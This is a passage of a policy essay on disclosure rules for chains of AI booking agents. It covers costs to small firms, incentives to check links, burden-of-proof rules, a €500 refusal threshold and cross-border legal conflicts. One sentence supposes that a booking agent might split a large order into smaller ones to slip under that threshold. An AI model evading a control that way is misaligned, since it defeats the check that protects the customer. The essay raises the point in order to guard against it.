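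One compromise is to publish the causes and shares immediately and name the boundaries later. Security researchers similarly report a flaw privately and publish it after the supplier has had time to repair it. A rule could let the company withhold the names until the review date in the notice, but should not let it keep extending that date. Where a market is so small that a percentage alone could identify the partner, the regulator should be able to combine figures from several companies.

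### The cost to small firms

Disclosure has fixed costs, which are higher per booking for small firms. Suppose it costs €20,000 a year to count actions and write notices. If B handles 720,000 bookings a year, the cost is about three cents per booking. For an agency with 2,000 bookings, it is €10, which might exceed the profit on a cheap ticket. A uniform disclosure duty could push small agencies out of the market or onto a few large platforms.

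If small companies were exempt, any chain that passed through one would have a link about which nobody had to disclose anything, and a large company could route its orders through a small one to avoid disclosure. Ana's loss is also the same whether the agency at fault has five employees or 5,000.

Requiring less detail from small firms would be better than exempting them. An agency with no signed records could write one sentence: "We keep only our own unsigned logs, for all bookings." This would take almost no effort, and A would learn what it needs to know. The larger company at each boundary could supply the form and the counts, since its software already processes the orders. Precedents for lighter treatment include the AI Act's lower ceiling on fines for small firms and DORA's reduced duties for the smallest ones.

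### The incentive not to look

If companies must disclose only the gaps they know about, their safest course is not to look for any. Let c be the cost of checking a link, L the business a company loses by disclosing a gap, and q the probability that checking reveals a gap. Assume the company discloses honestly and cannot repair a gap immediately.

| Rule | Cost of not checking | Expected cost of checking |
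|---|---|---|
| Disclose only known gaps | 0 | c + qL |
| Treat every unchecked link as a gap | L | c + qL |

If a company must disclose only "known gaps", it never gains by checking a link. Not checking costs it nothing, while checking has an expected cost of c + qL, where c is the cost of the check, q is the probability that it finds a gap, and L is the loss from disclosing one. If unchecked links also count as gaps, not checking costs L, so the company gains by checking whenever c + qL < L. With c = €2,000, L = €10,000 and q = 0.5, checking has an expected cost of €7,000, compared with €10,000 for not checking. The model clause therefore covers a party that "has not checked".

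The calculation leaves out dishonesty. A company could claim to have checked a link when it hadn't, so somebody has to test a sample of its claims. If the check is very expensive, or almost certain to find a gap, the company will disclose the link as unchecked rather than check it, but A still learns that it cannot rely on the link.

Australia's planned protection for timely reports would also make it less risky for organisations to know about their gaps. Critics can reasonably object that such protection lets a company avoid the consequences of a failure by reporting it. The protection should therefore cover regulatory penalties but not compensation, so that B would still owe Ana for a ticket outside her grant.

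Rules on the burden of proof can have a similar effect without a reporting system. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment provider must prove that a disputed payment was authenticated and accurately recorded. Its own record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove the customer authorised the payment. A provider that may have to pay for missing evidence has a reason to look for gaps early. At the conference that Biometric Update covered, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said that protection against agents' fraudulent purchases currently comes from credit card rules, and that long-term trust will need regulation.

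### Disclosing a gap, closing it or refusing the action

Some will argue that disclosure is too weak, and that the law should require companies to close the gaps or refuse actions they cannot support. If every travel agent tells Ana that nobody can prove the airline saw her limit, she gains little from knowing it. Long notices might also lead people to click through reflexively, as NIST describes for approvals.

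Many companies could not currently comply with a general duty to close gaps. No widely deployed method combines the audit evidence, and NIST accepts that standards fall short of its own tenets. Such a duty could in practice ban agents from dealing with strangers, even for harmless tasks like comparing fares. It could also lead companies to report gaps as closed when they had only changed the paperwork.

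A duty to refuse is more practical because it can apply to a narrow class of actions. The rule might require C to hold any agent's non-refundable order above €500 until C has the customer's grant or a direct confirmation. If 60 of B's 520 orders in a quarter met that description, C would hold fewer than five a week. Ana's ticket would have been one of them. The threshold would be arbitrary. B's agent might also split a large order into smaller ones to stay below it, so the rule should count related orders together.

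Disclosure is the better default for cheap or reversible actions, while refusal is better for actions that could cause serious, irreversible loss. Disclosure also gives lawmakers the figures they need to set the boundary between the two, such as how many orders a week a €500 threshold would stop.

### When two countries' rules conflict

Suppose A is in Spain, B in Singapore and C in Australia. If one country allows 24 hours for a notice and another allows 72, a company subject to both can comply by meeting the shorter deadline. Compliance is harder if one country requires a disclosure that another forbids. China's Data Security Law, for example, prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Under EU data protection law, a foreign court's order alone does not make it lawful to send personal data abroad.

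One answer is to apply the law of the principal's country throughout the chain. Ana would then have the same protection whichever airline her agent chose. But C sells to customers from many countries and, in this case, doesn't know who the principal is. The alternative is to apply the law of the place where the relying party acts, which C knows but Ana may not.

A and B can agree by contract which law governs notices between them, but they cannot contract out of mandatory rules. In the EU, a choice of law in A's terms would not normally deprive Ana of the consumer protection she has at home if A does business there. It seems most workable to split the question, so that C's local law determines whether C may complete the sale and Ana's determines what A has to tell her. Each company would answer to the regulators with power over it for its own records and notices, but not for another company's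 failure to give notice.

If a foreign law forbids B to release a record, B should report the record as withheld and name the law, unless the law also forbids B to reveal the restriction. A can then refuse the booking or accept the risk. B should not be able to use the law to have the missing record counted as a pass.
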